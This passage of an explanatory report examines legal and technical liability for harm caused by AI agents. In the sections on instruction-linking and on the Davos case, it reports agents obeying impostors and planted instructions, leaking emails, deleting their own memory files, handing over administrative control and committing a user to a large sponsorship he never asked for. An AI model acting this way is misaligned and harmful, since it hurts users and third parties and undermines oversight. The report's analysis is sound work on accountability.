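| OAuth 2.0 and extensions | Permission from a user to one agent, sometimes naming both | Dependable tracing once that agent passes the job on |
| SPIFFE | Proof of which running process sent a request | Any statement of what the process may do |
| Signed web-bot requests | Proof of which operator sent a request | The customer for whom the operator was acting |
| AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | A design that combines existing standards for agents | Finished sections on security |
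| Concept paper from NIST, the US standards agency | Five areas for further work | Instructions for building anything |

Developers commonly use MCP to connect agents to tools and A2A to connect agents to one another. Both protocols leave most questions of identity to other standards, such as OAuth. A bank could use OAuth today to check a user's delegation to an agent reasonably well, provided that only one agent was involved.

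### How much identification to require

A credential is only as informative as the identity check behind it. South and colleagues would accept anything from an email account to a stronger digital identity, depending on the setting.

| Check | What it proves | Cost in privacy and access | Harm that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Somebody controls an inbox | Very low; almost anyone can get one | Small and reversible, such as a wrong restaurant booking |
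| Payment card | Somebody has the details of a card, probably issued to a named customer | Reveals a name and billing details; excludes people without cards | Ordinary purchases and modest losses |
| Government document | A named person exists and, with a face check, was present at sign-up | Creates a store of sensitive documents; excludes people who lack them | Large transfers, medical records, mass messages to strangers |
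| Business registration | A company exists and has named directors | Low, since registers are often public; excludes informal groups | Payroll, critical infrastructure, large fleets of agents |

A business registration does not prove that the person at the keyboard may act for the company, so the deployer needs separate evidence of that. Fraudsters can pass the card check with stolen details. All four checks are also limited because they happen at sign-up. Inspecting a passport in January does not establish who typed an instruction in June, so a dangerous action needs a fresh check just before the agent takes it, such as a fingerprint on the user's own phone.

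The level of checking should depend on the worst thing the agent's permissions allow. As a rough calculation, suppose a document check costs £2 per user, and that without it one user in 1,000 would cause a loss that nobody could trace. If the typical loss is £500, the expected loss is 50p per user, which is less than the check costs. If the typical loss is £20,000, the expected loss is £20 per user, and the check looks worthwhile. This calculation overstates the check's value, because it leaves out the loss of privacy and assumes that the money can be recovered from anyone who is traced. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) similarly suggests that attaching a user's identity may be appropriate only in high-stakes settings, such as a company's use of AI with critical infrastructure.

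In the Melbourne gym case, a stricter check would have achieved nothing. Bird has never disputed that he gave the instructions.

### Pseudonyms that a valid claim can lift

A website can block a misbehaving agent without knowing its user's name. The name matters mainly when somebody wants compensation, so it can be kept hidden until then.

In such a design, the identity provider checks the user's document once and gives each website a different code for that user. South and colleagues mention such codes as a way to stop services combining what they know about a person. A victim would send the code and evidence of the harm to a court or an independent adjudicator. The user could object, and the provider would disclose the name only if the court or adjudicator found that the agent had probably caused the harm. To guard against misuse, two organisations could each hold half of the key that unlocks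 the name.

English courts can already use a *Norwich Pharmacal* order to make an innocent intermediary identify a suspected wrongdoer, but going to court over a £40 loss makes no sense. For small claims, the provider could forward the complaint to the user and disclose the name only if the user ignored it. Lifting the pseudonym helps only if the provider has checked the user's real identity, rather than just collecting a throwaway email address.

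### How the link between user and instruction breaks

Shared accounts are the most common problem. If five employees use one login, the record shows only that the instructions came from the firm. That may be enough for a supplier who wants the firm to pay, but the firm cannot tell from it which employee was careless. A stolen account is worse because the record identifies an innocent person as the user. Login times, devices and locations can help that person show that someone else was using the account.

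An agent may also obey the wrong person without any theft. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed demonstration in *Agents of Chaos*. They gave several OpenClaw agents, the kind Bird used, email and chat accounts, lasting memory and control of virtual computers. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, and many tried to make them fail.

The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. One agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails, then the text of nine messages unrelated to that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number but disclosed it when the same person asked for the whole email. An agent that had recognised an impostor in one conversation accepted the same impostor in a new one, where it had no history of the earlier attempt. It then deleted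 its own memory files and handed over administrative control. In a later test, an impostor got an agent to send a fabricated accusation about a named person to its whole mailing list.

Shapira and colleagues conducted their study in a laboratory and report no compensation claims. One agent disabled its owner's email system at an outsider's request, and the owner had to reinstall it. The researchers list the outsider, the owner, the agent software's developers and the model's provider as possibly to blame, but leave open who was.

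These results show that such failures happen but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say that they were looking for vulnerabilities, not estimating failure rates, and they gave the agents unusually free control of their computers. Some attacks failed, but one of the successful defences relied on a flawed check. Two agents rejected an email whose sender claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents checked this by asking whoever was using the account that had supposedly been taken over. If the story had been true, they would have left the impostor in control and the owner locked out.

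Someone can plant instructions for an agent without access to anyone's account. Suppose a fraudster adds a line to the plumber's invoice that gives new bank details. The user's request to pay is genuine and the credential is valid, but a stranger has chosen where the money goes. Mostafavi (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, attributes this weakness to agents receiving both data and commands as ordinary language, whereas a conventional program keeps them apart. A model does not follow every instruction it reads, so Mostafavi goes too far in equating any untrusted text with executable code. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, one attempt to plant instructions failed, but another succeeded. An agent adopted an outside document as its rules, and a participant who could edit the document got the agent to remove people from a chat server. Shapira and colleagues consider the problem structural, so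 better training may reduce it without ending it. An investigator therefore has to trace where both the original request and the words that led to the harmful action came from.

Otsuka and colleagues state that when an agent passes authority to a sub-agent, it may narrow the permissions but must never widen them. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the user allowed and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets passed to successive agents, then *P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂. An agent with a £500 limit might give a second agent a £200 limit, and the second agent could then give a third no more than £200. South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent restate its permissions in structured form, for either the user or the first agent to approve. Approval by the first agent is convenient, but it means no person has looked at the limits.

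Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. A firm that hosts its own agents can issue them credentials through its existing staff login system, as South and colleagues point out, but someone who wants to stay hidden won't issue any. A website that serves only agents can refuse those without identifiers, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* recognises that this is harder for services that also have human visitors. An agent that controls an ordinary browser may look like a human visitor. Credentials mostly identify people who are willing to be identified, although a cautious service can use them to turn everyone else away.

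### Who should bear a loss caused by an intruder

The intruder should pay, but victims often cannot find the intruder or recover any money, and the loss then falls on somebody who did nothing dishonest.

Agency law, which governs people who act for others, sometimes holds account holders responsible for acts they never authorised. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, they may be responsible if a reasonable outsider would have believed that they had authorised the act. That belief normally has to rest on something the account holder did, which might include lending someone a password but probably not having it stolen. South and colleagues expect verifiable credentials to reduce reliance on this doctrine, because a website could check authority directly. Credentials may also make it harder for some users to dispute an order they say was not theirs, since the shop can point to a valid signature.

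A second American rule favours parties who carry out checks. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 states have adopted, a party that follows an agreed security procedure may be able to escape the consequences of an error that the other party missed by skipping it. South and colleagues see credential checks as the modern equivalent of such a procedure. The rule concerns errors, though, and a court might not treat a fraudster's planted instruction as one.

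It is fairest to start by asking which honest party could most easily have kept the intruder out. Depending on the case, that could be a user who shared a password, a deployer whose software accepted a display name as proof of identity, or a website that accepted a cancelled credential. Planted instructions are harder to judge because the user, deployer and website may all have taken reasonable care. In that case, the deployer seems the best party to hold responsible because it selects the software, can test it against known attacks and can spread the cost across its customers. An ordinary user cannot see the planted text and may not know that such attacks exist.

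The main objection is that fully protected users would have little reason to restrict what their agents can do. A small excess, like the one on a car insurance policy, would preserve some incentive to do so. A user who runs their own agent is also the deployer, so they would still bear the loss. This is harsh on hobbyists, but it is hard to see why a stranger harmed by their agent should bear it instead.

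### The proposed AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate commerce committee. The bill would give people the right to use an agent of their choice on large online platforms. The June discussion draft from Warner's office defines these as platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers, which would exclude most gym-booking systems.

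The draft requires anyone who offers an agent to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses a platform's special interface. This includes people who run agents only for themselves, so an American who ran OpenClaw at home would have to register before the agent could use a large shopping platform through that interface. The FTC would also write rules to make access requests verifiable. The draft does not specify whether a user must prove their identity with an email address, a passport or something else.

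The user must expressly authorise the agent within a limited scope. The agent may pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission, which the user can withdraw. The second agent then owes the same duties as the first. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), a summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, adds that agents must show websites that they are validly authorised.

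Users must have an easy way to revoke the agent's authority, and the system must promptly notify the platform when they do. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards for delegation credentials, real-time revocation and auditable records.

The draft would require agents to keep real-time records and show them to the user on request, except those the user has told the agent to delete. It gives third parties no right to see any records. A user whose agent had harmed somebody could therefore delete the best evidence, unless a separate law required the user to preserve it.

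In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, the law professor Goodman (2026) doubts that the technology for reliable records, revocation and security is ready, though she thinks legislation could help bring it about. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the bill as introduced also assumes that agents will access platforms through a separate channel, and does not address an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to be the user.

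The draft bill leaves most of the liability question open. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it has no rule on when an agent can legally bind its user, or on how users, sellers, platforms and agent providers should divide the loss when an authenticated agent does something unauthorised. The FTC could count each affected user as a separate violation when it sets a fine, but the bill has no scheme for compensating victims. It would also create a working group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm to businesses and the government from fraud, misuse or genuine mistake by agents. The group's task would not cover harm to private individuals such as the displaced gym customer.

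## Finding the step that caused the harm

Once an investigator has the record and knows who gave the instruction, they need to find out what went wrong between the instruction and the loss. The last harmful entry in the log is usually easy to spot, but the error often happened earlier. The plumber's £4,800 left the account in a bank transfer, but the agent had already got the figure wrong before the transfer.

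### Working back from the loss

The investigator starts by describing the harmful event as narrowly as the record allows. "The bank accepted a transfer of £4,800 for a £480 invoice" is better than "the agent mishandled a bill", because the description determines what would count as preventing the harm.

The next stage is to trace the inputs the event depended on. The transfer needed an amount, an approval and a permission. The agent produced the amount by rewriting "480.0" after the bank rejected that format, and it tried again because the deployer had instructed it, in the system prompt, to retry failed payments. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates this stage by having a model link each step to the earlier steps whose content it used. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong total appeared at step 19, but the fault lay at step 16, where an agent misread a correct table of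 film rankings that another agent had retrieved at step 12.

The investigator then marks each point where another choice would have prevented the harm.

| Point in the run | Other choice | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer's standing instruction | Report a failed payment instead of retrying | No second transfer |
| User's permission limit | £500 instead of £5,000 | Bank refuses £4,800 |
| Bank's format rule | Accept "480.0" | First attempt pays the right sum |
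| Agent's rewriting of the amount | "480.00" | Second attempt pays the right sum |
| Software's approval check | Ask again when the amount changes | User sees £4,800 and can refuse |

The overpayment depended on all five steps, although nobody would blame the bank for refusing a badly formatted number. To test whether a step caused the harm, the investigator restores the run to the moment before it, changes only that step and lets the agent continue.

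### When two faults would each have been enough

Courts usually start with the but-for test, which treats a factor as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a hospital doctor sent away a man who had unknowingly drunk arsenic. His widow lost her claim because he would have died even if the doctor had treated him.

The test fails when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose two agents from different suppliers email the same client list to the same stranger within a second of each other. If one email had not been sent, the stranger would still have received the list from the other, so each supplier can say that its agent made no difference. Under a literal reading of the test, neither email caused the leak.

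American courts generally reject that result. In *Kingston v Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a locomotive merged with another fire and destroyed the claimant's property, and the railway had to pay. English courts apply the but-for test more strictly, but the UK Supreme Court acknowledged its limits in the insurance case *FCA v Arch* (2021). The judges imagined 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, so no one person's push was necessary.

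An investigator should therefore change suspicious steps together as well as singly. If removing either email alone makes no difference but removing both prevents the leak, each was sufficient to cause it. If removing either one prevents the leak, both were necessary. Ten suspicious steps already have 1,024 combinations, so the investigator has to choose the plausible ones to test.

The program in *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) makes the model decide again at one step and then lets the run continue. A fresh decision at an early step also leads to fresh decisions at every later step, so a harmless opening move can appear to matter. Shah tries to solve this problem by picking the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. In a run where a support agent obeyed an instruction planted in a customer's message, the step chosen under this rule is the decision to refund,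 not the later command that issued the refund.

That rule identifies a single step, so it works poorly when several steps jointly cause the harm. For those cases, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each step's effect over different combinations of the others. In an artificial three-step run where harm required errors at two steps, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third almost nothing. Shah tested it on invented runs with known answers, which is a sensible first check but does not show how it would perform on a real incident.

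### Why a replay can end differently

A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. Setting the randomness to zero does not fully solve this on a hosted service because, as Shah explains, the way the provider groups requests causes tiny rounding differences. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly.

Websites may have changed by the time an investigator replays the task with one step altered. Stored copies of what the agent read solve this up to the altered step, but after that the agent may do something for which the record has no response. If it makes a £480 payment that isn't in the record, the investigator needs a simulated bank to respond, and the simulation may be wrong. The developer may also have updated or withdrawn the model, in which case the replay shows what a different model would have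 done. Recording the version number helps only if someone can still run that version.

A replay can differ from the original run even when it doesn't call a model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the agents' recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. Using the declared settings, they reproduced 42 runs by their strictest standard. Resetting the random number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches were trivial differences in the expiry text of login tokens. Four cases were more troubling because the printed output and the pass-or-fail verdict matched, but the contents of the phone database did not. For a disputed payment, the investigator should therefore compare account balances and not rely on the agent's message that it has finished. Liu and Lu studied one old version of one environment,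 so their percentages may not apply elsewhere.

### Turning replays into a frequency

One replay proves little, so the investigator needs many. Suppose the harm occurs in 18 of 20 replays without a confirmation gate and in 2 of 20 with one. Because these samples are small, the true rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97% without the gate and from 3% to 30% with it, but those ranges are still far apart.

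We can also use the figures to estimate roughly how often the harm would have happened anyway. At worst, the 2 runs that went wrong despite the gate would also have gone wrong without it, so the gate would have prevented 16 of the 18 harmful outcomes, or 89%. Civil courts generally ask whether something is more likely than not, so this would be good evidence that the missing gate was a but-for cause.

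If the gate had a smaller effect, reducing harmful runs only from 18 to 12, it would have prevented between 6 and 8 of the 18, or at most 44%. A claim based on the missing gate could then fail, even though the gate would have removed a third of the risk.

The numbers don't show whether this particular user would have refused the payment. Whoever runs the simulation has to decide how the simulated user behaves at the gate, and a simulated user who reads every screen will make any gate look effective. The numbers also don't establish that the deployer was careless, which depends on how burdensome the gate would have been and what the deployer knew about the risk.

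Investigators need unaltered replays for comparison. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied failed runs from a simulated retailer's back office, where agents issued refunds and adjusted stock. When they restarted failed runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the restarts succeeded. An investigator who changed one step, replayed the run once and saw it succeed could easily credit the change for a success that was due to chance.

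### Asking a model to find the faulty step

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so researchers have tried giving the record to a model and asking it to identify the step at fault. Work on this grew quickly after *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, built from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents. The tasks were research questions, and the harm was a wrong answer. Three experts labelled the earliest error in each run whose correction would have made the run succeed, and the agent that made the error.

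The experts spent about 84 hours on this, just under half an hour per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the agent at fault 53.5% of the time and the exact step only 14.2% of the time. Those figures are now out of date.

| Method and test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Best results of Zhang and colleagues, Who&When, 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
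| Deng and colleagues, Who&When, 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues, part of Who&When Pro, 2026 | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Directly asking a recent model which step caused a failure works much better than it did in 2025. Zheng, Wu and colleagues tested 12 models this way in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra did best on short Who&When runs, finding the right step in 52.4% of them, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did best on long ones, with 39.3%.

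The higher scores on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, are less trustworthy because its makers inserted errors into the runs, and the insertions left traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that, in two of the dataset's agent systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps by reading each step in isolation. The system in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 91.4% on Who&When Pro after training on other runs from the same dataset, but only 45.4% and 33.3% on the two parts of the original Who&When. It may have learned some of those traces. Scores on the original dataset are a better guide for disputes over errors that nobody planted.

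Some failures have no faulty step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, examined 596 failures by customer-service agents and found only 66 with a step that made success impossible. Usually the agent just stopped. In such cases, researchers label the point where it gave up, so a rule that always selects the last step can score very well without using the content of any step. Likewise, if an agent forgets to renew its user's insurance, the investigator has to choose the moment when the agent should have acted.

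The choice of label can also determine who looks responsible. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a second agent, which is meant to check facts, misses it. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is at fault because its error came earliest. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the checker because the run was still recoverable until then. Both errors are but-for causes. In the plumber's invoice case, the first rule identifies the agent's rewriting of the amount as the cause, and the second identifies the software's approval check. Different companies may have built the agent and the software. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) sensibly proposes that benchmarks should accept several defensible answers.

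Better records make it easier to identify the step that caused a failure. When Chen and colleagues gave a model the agents' inputs and settings as well as their outputs, its accuracy in identifying the step rose from 17% to 30%, and to 33% with the ability to rerun the system. They also judged that at least 21% of the Who&When failures cannot be reliably attributed from outputs alone.

Canale and Soulis use no labels. They asked 13 models to pick one step in each of 62 failed runs and propose a replacement action, then replayed the run to see whether the correction worked. The best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over unaltered replays, but there were 5 failures that no model repaired. When they gave one model the same failures twice, it chose the same step only 74% of the time. Their score also rewards a model for repairing a run, even if the step it changed did not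 cause the failure.

A model's answer can therefore help narrow down which steps to replay, but it doesn't prove which step caused the harm. In a dispute over a large sum, half an hour of an expert's time costs little compared with the amount at stake.

### The responsibility tensor

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, want to go from causes to a numerical share of responsibility for each party. Their causal attribution function is

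*κ*(*p*, *ω*, *τ*) = Pr[*ω* | *τ*] − Pr[*ω* | *τ*₋ₚ]

where *p* is a party, *ω* the harm, *τ* the run and *τ*₋ₚ the same run with that party's relevant decisions removed or neutralised. For a deployer that left out the confirmation gate in the earlier example, *κ* would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

A party's share of responsibility, *ρ*, is proportional to *κ* if the party could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as regulators, that could have closed the gap. The responsibility tensor *R* is a three-way table with an entry for each party, harm and dimension of responsibility, such as regulation, standards or professionalism. A party's share is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by a weight *w* for its dimension: *ρ* = Σ *w*ₖ*R*ₖ.

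The paper's incident comes from WebArena, a benchmark of web-browsing tasks, and involves no real victim. A monitor flags a misdirected search about a quarter of the way through a run, with a risk score of 0.510, and later a detour to an outside search engine, with a score of 0.434. Hu and colleagues trace the search to the developer of an add-on, who set no limits on where the agent should look, and the detour to a platform operator that did not restrict browsing. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer for not testing the combination, almost none to the user, and the rest to institutions, but give no numbers for these shares.

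We cannot get the missing numbers from the risk scores, which measure how often runs that reached a similar state soon failed. A difficult task might cause both a bad search and a failure, so the scores don't show whether the search caused the failure. To estimate *κ*, somebody would have to rerun the task with a better search.

Another problem is that changing the weights changes the shares, even when nothing about the run has changed. Suppose the add-on developer scores 0.6 for standards and 0.1 for regulation, the platform operator scores 0.1 and 0.6, and other parties account for the rest. With a weight of 0.7 on standards and 0.3 on regulation, the developer's share is 45% and the operator's is 25%. Swapping the weights swaps these shares. The weighting also conflicts with the rule that shares are proportional to *κ*, unless somebody adjusts the table's entries to cancel the effect of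 the weights.

*κ* measures causation, but the weights depend on a judgement about which duties matter most. Hu and colleagues accept this and leave the weights to whoever governs each field, so that people can argue about them openly. That is better than hiding the judgement, but a court should not treat the resulting percentage as a measurement. The foreseeability test is also partly a judgement, since it depends on what a reasonable party should have known.

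The function also has the same weakness as the but-for test. In the case of the two leaked emails, removing either supplier leaves the probability of harm at 100%, so *κ* is zero for both. The formula would assign all responsibility for the leak to institutions and none to the companies whose agents sent the list.

### Runs that cross several companies

Suppose a firm's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for a price, then pays £4,800 for goods priced at $4,800. If both companies logged only the number and not the whole message, nobody can tell whether the message lacked a currency or the purchasing agent ignored it.

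Srinivasan argues in a post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that current liability rules assume a person chose the particular system that acted, an assumption that fails when one agent picks another during the run. The deployer may not know which agents took part. California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of three companies should be liable.

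Srinivasan would require a log at every hand-off, recording which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. Each agent would also need a verifiable identity, and legislators would set rules for allocating liability between the companies. There is a strong case for making the logs mandatory, because a company that keeps good ones bears the cost and the legal risk while most of the benefit goes to other people. Without a mandate, a company might keep no logs, and a court could not order it to disclose records that don't exist.

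The objections to a record-keeping duty are cost, confidentiality and privacy. A narrow duty would address much of this. Both companies would store the message that passed between them under a shared reference number, and each could keep its prompts and internal steps private unless a court ordered otherwise. A mismatch between the two copies would show investigators where to look. The duty could start with payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, where a missing record of the hand-off is most likely to matter.

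Shared messages would also make partial replay possible. The buyer cannot rerun the supplier's agent, but it can change the message its own agent received and run that agent again. If its agent pays correctly in 19 of 20 replays when the message includes "USD", the missing label probably mattered. If the agent still pays in pounds, the buyer should check its own software.

### When the records are missing

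A court must still decide the case if the log is missing. It can sometimes draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones from a jewel that a chimney sweep's boy had found. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

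US federal courts are stricter about when lost electronic records can count against a party. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable only if the party had a duty to preserve it and meant to deprive the other side of it. If the loss was careless, the judge may order milder measures to offset the other side's disadvantage. A deployer that routinely deletes logs after six months, before anyone has complained, would normally face neither consequence, so the rule does little to encourage deployers to keep good records in the first place.

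English courts can help a claimant when the defendant failed in a duty to create evidence. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), an employer had not measured the noise on its ships. The Court of Appeal said that in such a case judges should view the claimant's evidence generously and the employer's critically. The same reasoning could help someone harmed by an agent if its deployer had a legal duty to keep logs, but most agents are not yet covered by such a duty. A legal requirement to log hand-offs would therefore help claimants even when a company ignored it.

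Courts occasionally shift the burden of proof to defendants. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards the claimant, who could not prove whose shot had hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California held each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot was not his. A person harmed by a chain of three agents might use the same argument, but would first have to show that every company sued had been careless. English courts have mostly confined their nearest equivalent to cancers caused by asbestos. The EU's new product liability rules contain separate presumptions of defect.

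Finally, a court may infer carelessness from the event itself, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain how it fell. The doctrine usually requires an accident that rarely happens without carelessness and involved something the defendant controlled. A payment of ten times the approved amount could well qualify if one company ran both the agent and its approval screen. The inference is much weaker when several companies' agents took part, or when a careful deployer could have suffered the same error. A deployer can respond by showing what precautions it took, but without a log it will struggle to prove that they were working at the time.

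## Deciding whether the user authorised the harmful step

The user who paid the plumber had named an invoice and approved a figure, so they clearly did not authorise a payment of £4,800. Most instructions are less specific. One evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a small San Francisco startup, asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. While he slept, the agent messaged people connected with the event, negotiated at length with a businessman in Switzerland and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report, he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

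The organisers might try to hold Heyneman to the sponsorship, and he might try to recover his loss from the company that supplied the agent. He could lose against the organisers and still win against the supplier, because the organisers saw only the agent's messages, while the supplier can find out what he had asked the agent to do.

### Express, implied and apparent authority

A restaurant owner who tells the manager to buy fish for up to £300 gives the manager express authority to do so. The manager also has implied authority to do things the owner didn't mention but which are an ordinary part of running a restaurant, such as ordering napkins, but not to sell the building.

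Apparent authority depends on what the owner has led outsiders to believe. If the owner privately forbids the manager to buy wine, a merchant who doesn't know about the ban can still make the owner pay for ten cases, because restaurant managers usually buy wine. In *Panorama Developments v Fidelis Furnishing Fabrics* (1971), a company secretary hired cars in the company's name and used them for his own purposes. The Court of Appeal made the company pay, since hiring cars was a normal part of a company secretary's job.

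Express and implied authority apply fairly well to software, because both depend on reading an instruction sensibly. "Book me a flight" implies permission to pay the fare. A request for a speaking slot implies permission to send messages and perhaps to accept a small fee, but hardly to commit a tiny company to $31,000.

Apparent authority is harder to apply to AI agents. The wine merchant relied on a common understanding of what managers do, but there is no common understanding yet of what an AI agent may agree to. Users who let an agent write from their email account give the impression that they stand behind its messages. But an outsider who knows that software wrote the messages has less excuse for assuming that the user authorised a large commitment.

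Ratification, which means adopting an unauthorised deal afterwards, applies to users with little change. If Heyneman had accepted the sponsor's benefits, he would have found it very hard to deny the contract. A user who discovers an unwanted deal should therefore reject it promptly.

Since *Collen v Wright* (1857), English courts have let third parties sue a person who wrongly claimed to have someone's authority. This personal liability does not carry over to an AI agent, because the agent has no assets and a claim against it would be worthless.

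### When an agent's contract binds the user

Heyneman could not escape the sponsorship simply because he was asleep. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers "electronic agents", programs that act without a person reviewing each action. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. A program and a person can also form one, for instance when the person freely takes a step that they have reason to know will complete the deal. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

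Section 14 makes such a contract possible but does not settle whether a particular user agreed to it. The federal E-SIGN Act leaves a similar question open. Under the Act, courts may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". When an agent exceeds its instructions, the parties will dispute whether its action meets that condition.

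The model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, is a template that countries can enact. Under article 7, the parties can agree how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, and that person cannot deny that the action is theirs solely because the outcome was unexpected. According to the official guide, the aim is to identify the person with the strongest link to the action, based on factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps.

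On these factors, the sponsorship was probably Heyneman's action, not the supplier's. But attribution does not settle who is liable. Article 7 leaves agency law in place, and the model law does not affect any claim a user has against the company that provided the system.

Contract law has other ways to deal with mistakes. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound when he meant the same price per piece, which made them about two-thirds cheaper. The buyer could not enforce the deal because he must have realised the price was a mistake. American courts have a similar rule.

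The Uniform Act also lets an individual cancel a transaction if they made a mistake while dealing with another party's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, and the program gave them no chance to correct it. The individual must act promptly and must not have benefited from the goods or payment. This rule covers the individual's own errors, so it probably does not help a user whose agent made the mistake.

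Article 8 of the UNCITRAL text, which countries may leave out, addresses the agent's mistakes directly. The other party cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions hold:

- the user could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it

Heyneman could probably show that a request for a speaking slot gave him no reason to expect a $31,000 commitment, although a clear warning from the supplier would weaken that argument. He would have more trouble showing that the organisers knew of the mistake, because companies routinely sponsor events at Davos and an acceptance at the normal price would not look like an error. His case would be stronger if the agent had told the organisers that it was software acting for a very small company.

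That seems a fair result where the outsider is innocent, since the user chose to send an agent into a negotiation. It is less fair to consumers, who often cannot judge what an agent might agree to. Businesses can settle the matter in advance because article 8 gives way to agreement. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, are drafting standard terms for that purpose, which the European Law Institute has not yet adopted. Some consumers may get protection from a card company instead. American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges related to agent error, according to CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*

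### Yao's framework

These contract rules do not help someone who never dealt with the agent, and they do not settle what the supplier owes the user. For those claims, Yao (2026) proposes in *Acting with AI* to classify the harmful step by how the user's plan relates to the agent's.

The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that two people act together when they intend to do something jointly, fit their plans around each other's, respond to each other, stay committed, and both know all this. Yao does not think current AI systems meet these conditions. But agents imitate a partner well enough for users to relax their oversight, and Yao expects harm where the imitation fails.

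| Relationship | Who plans | Human comparison | Who answers, in Yao's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user controls each step | None needed | The maker, if the tool is defective or lacks a warning |
| Joint planning, agent carries out | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Client and independent contractor | Developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
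| Joint planning, human carries out | The agent recommends and the human decides whether to act | Professional and specialist consultant | Depends on what the human could see of the system's uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent substitutes a goal of its own | Employer and employee on a "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

A homeowner who hires a roofer is generally not liable if the roofer carelessly drops a tile on a neighbour, because the roofer decides how to do the work. An employer generally is liable for employees' carelessness, because the employer controls how they work. Yao compares a user who says "arrange a speaking slot" to the homeowner. The company that gave the agent its tools and set no limits on them takes the roofer's place as the party to sue.

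The consultant comparison applies to cases like *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then kept defending them. A doctor who relies on a radiologist's reading must still question it if it is obviously wrong, but the radiologist may be liable for presenting a guess as a finding. By the same reasoning, Yao would hold the lawyers mainly responsible if the product had labelled its citations as unverified. If it had presented them as retrieved from a database, the developer might be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

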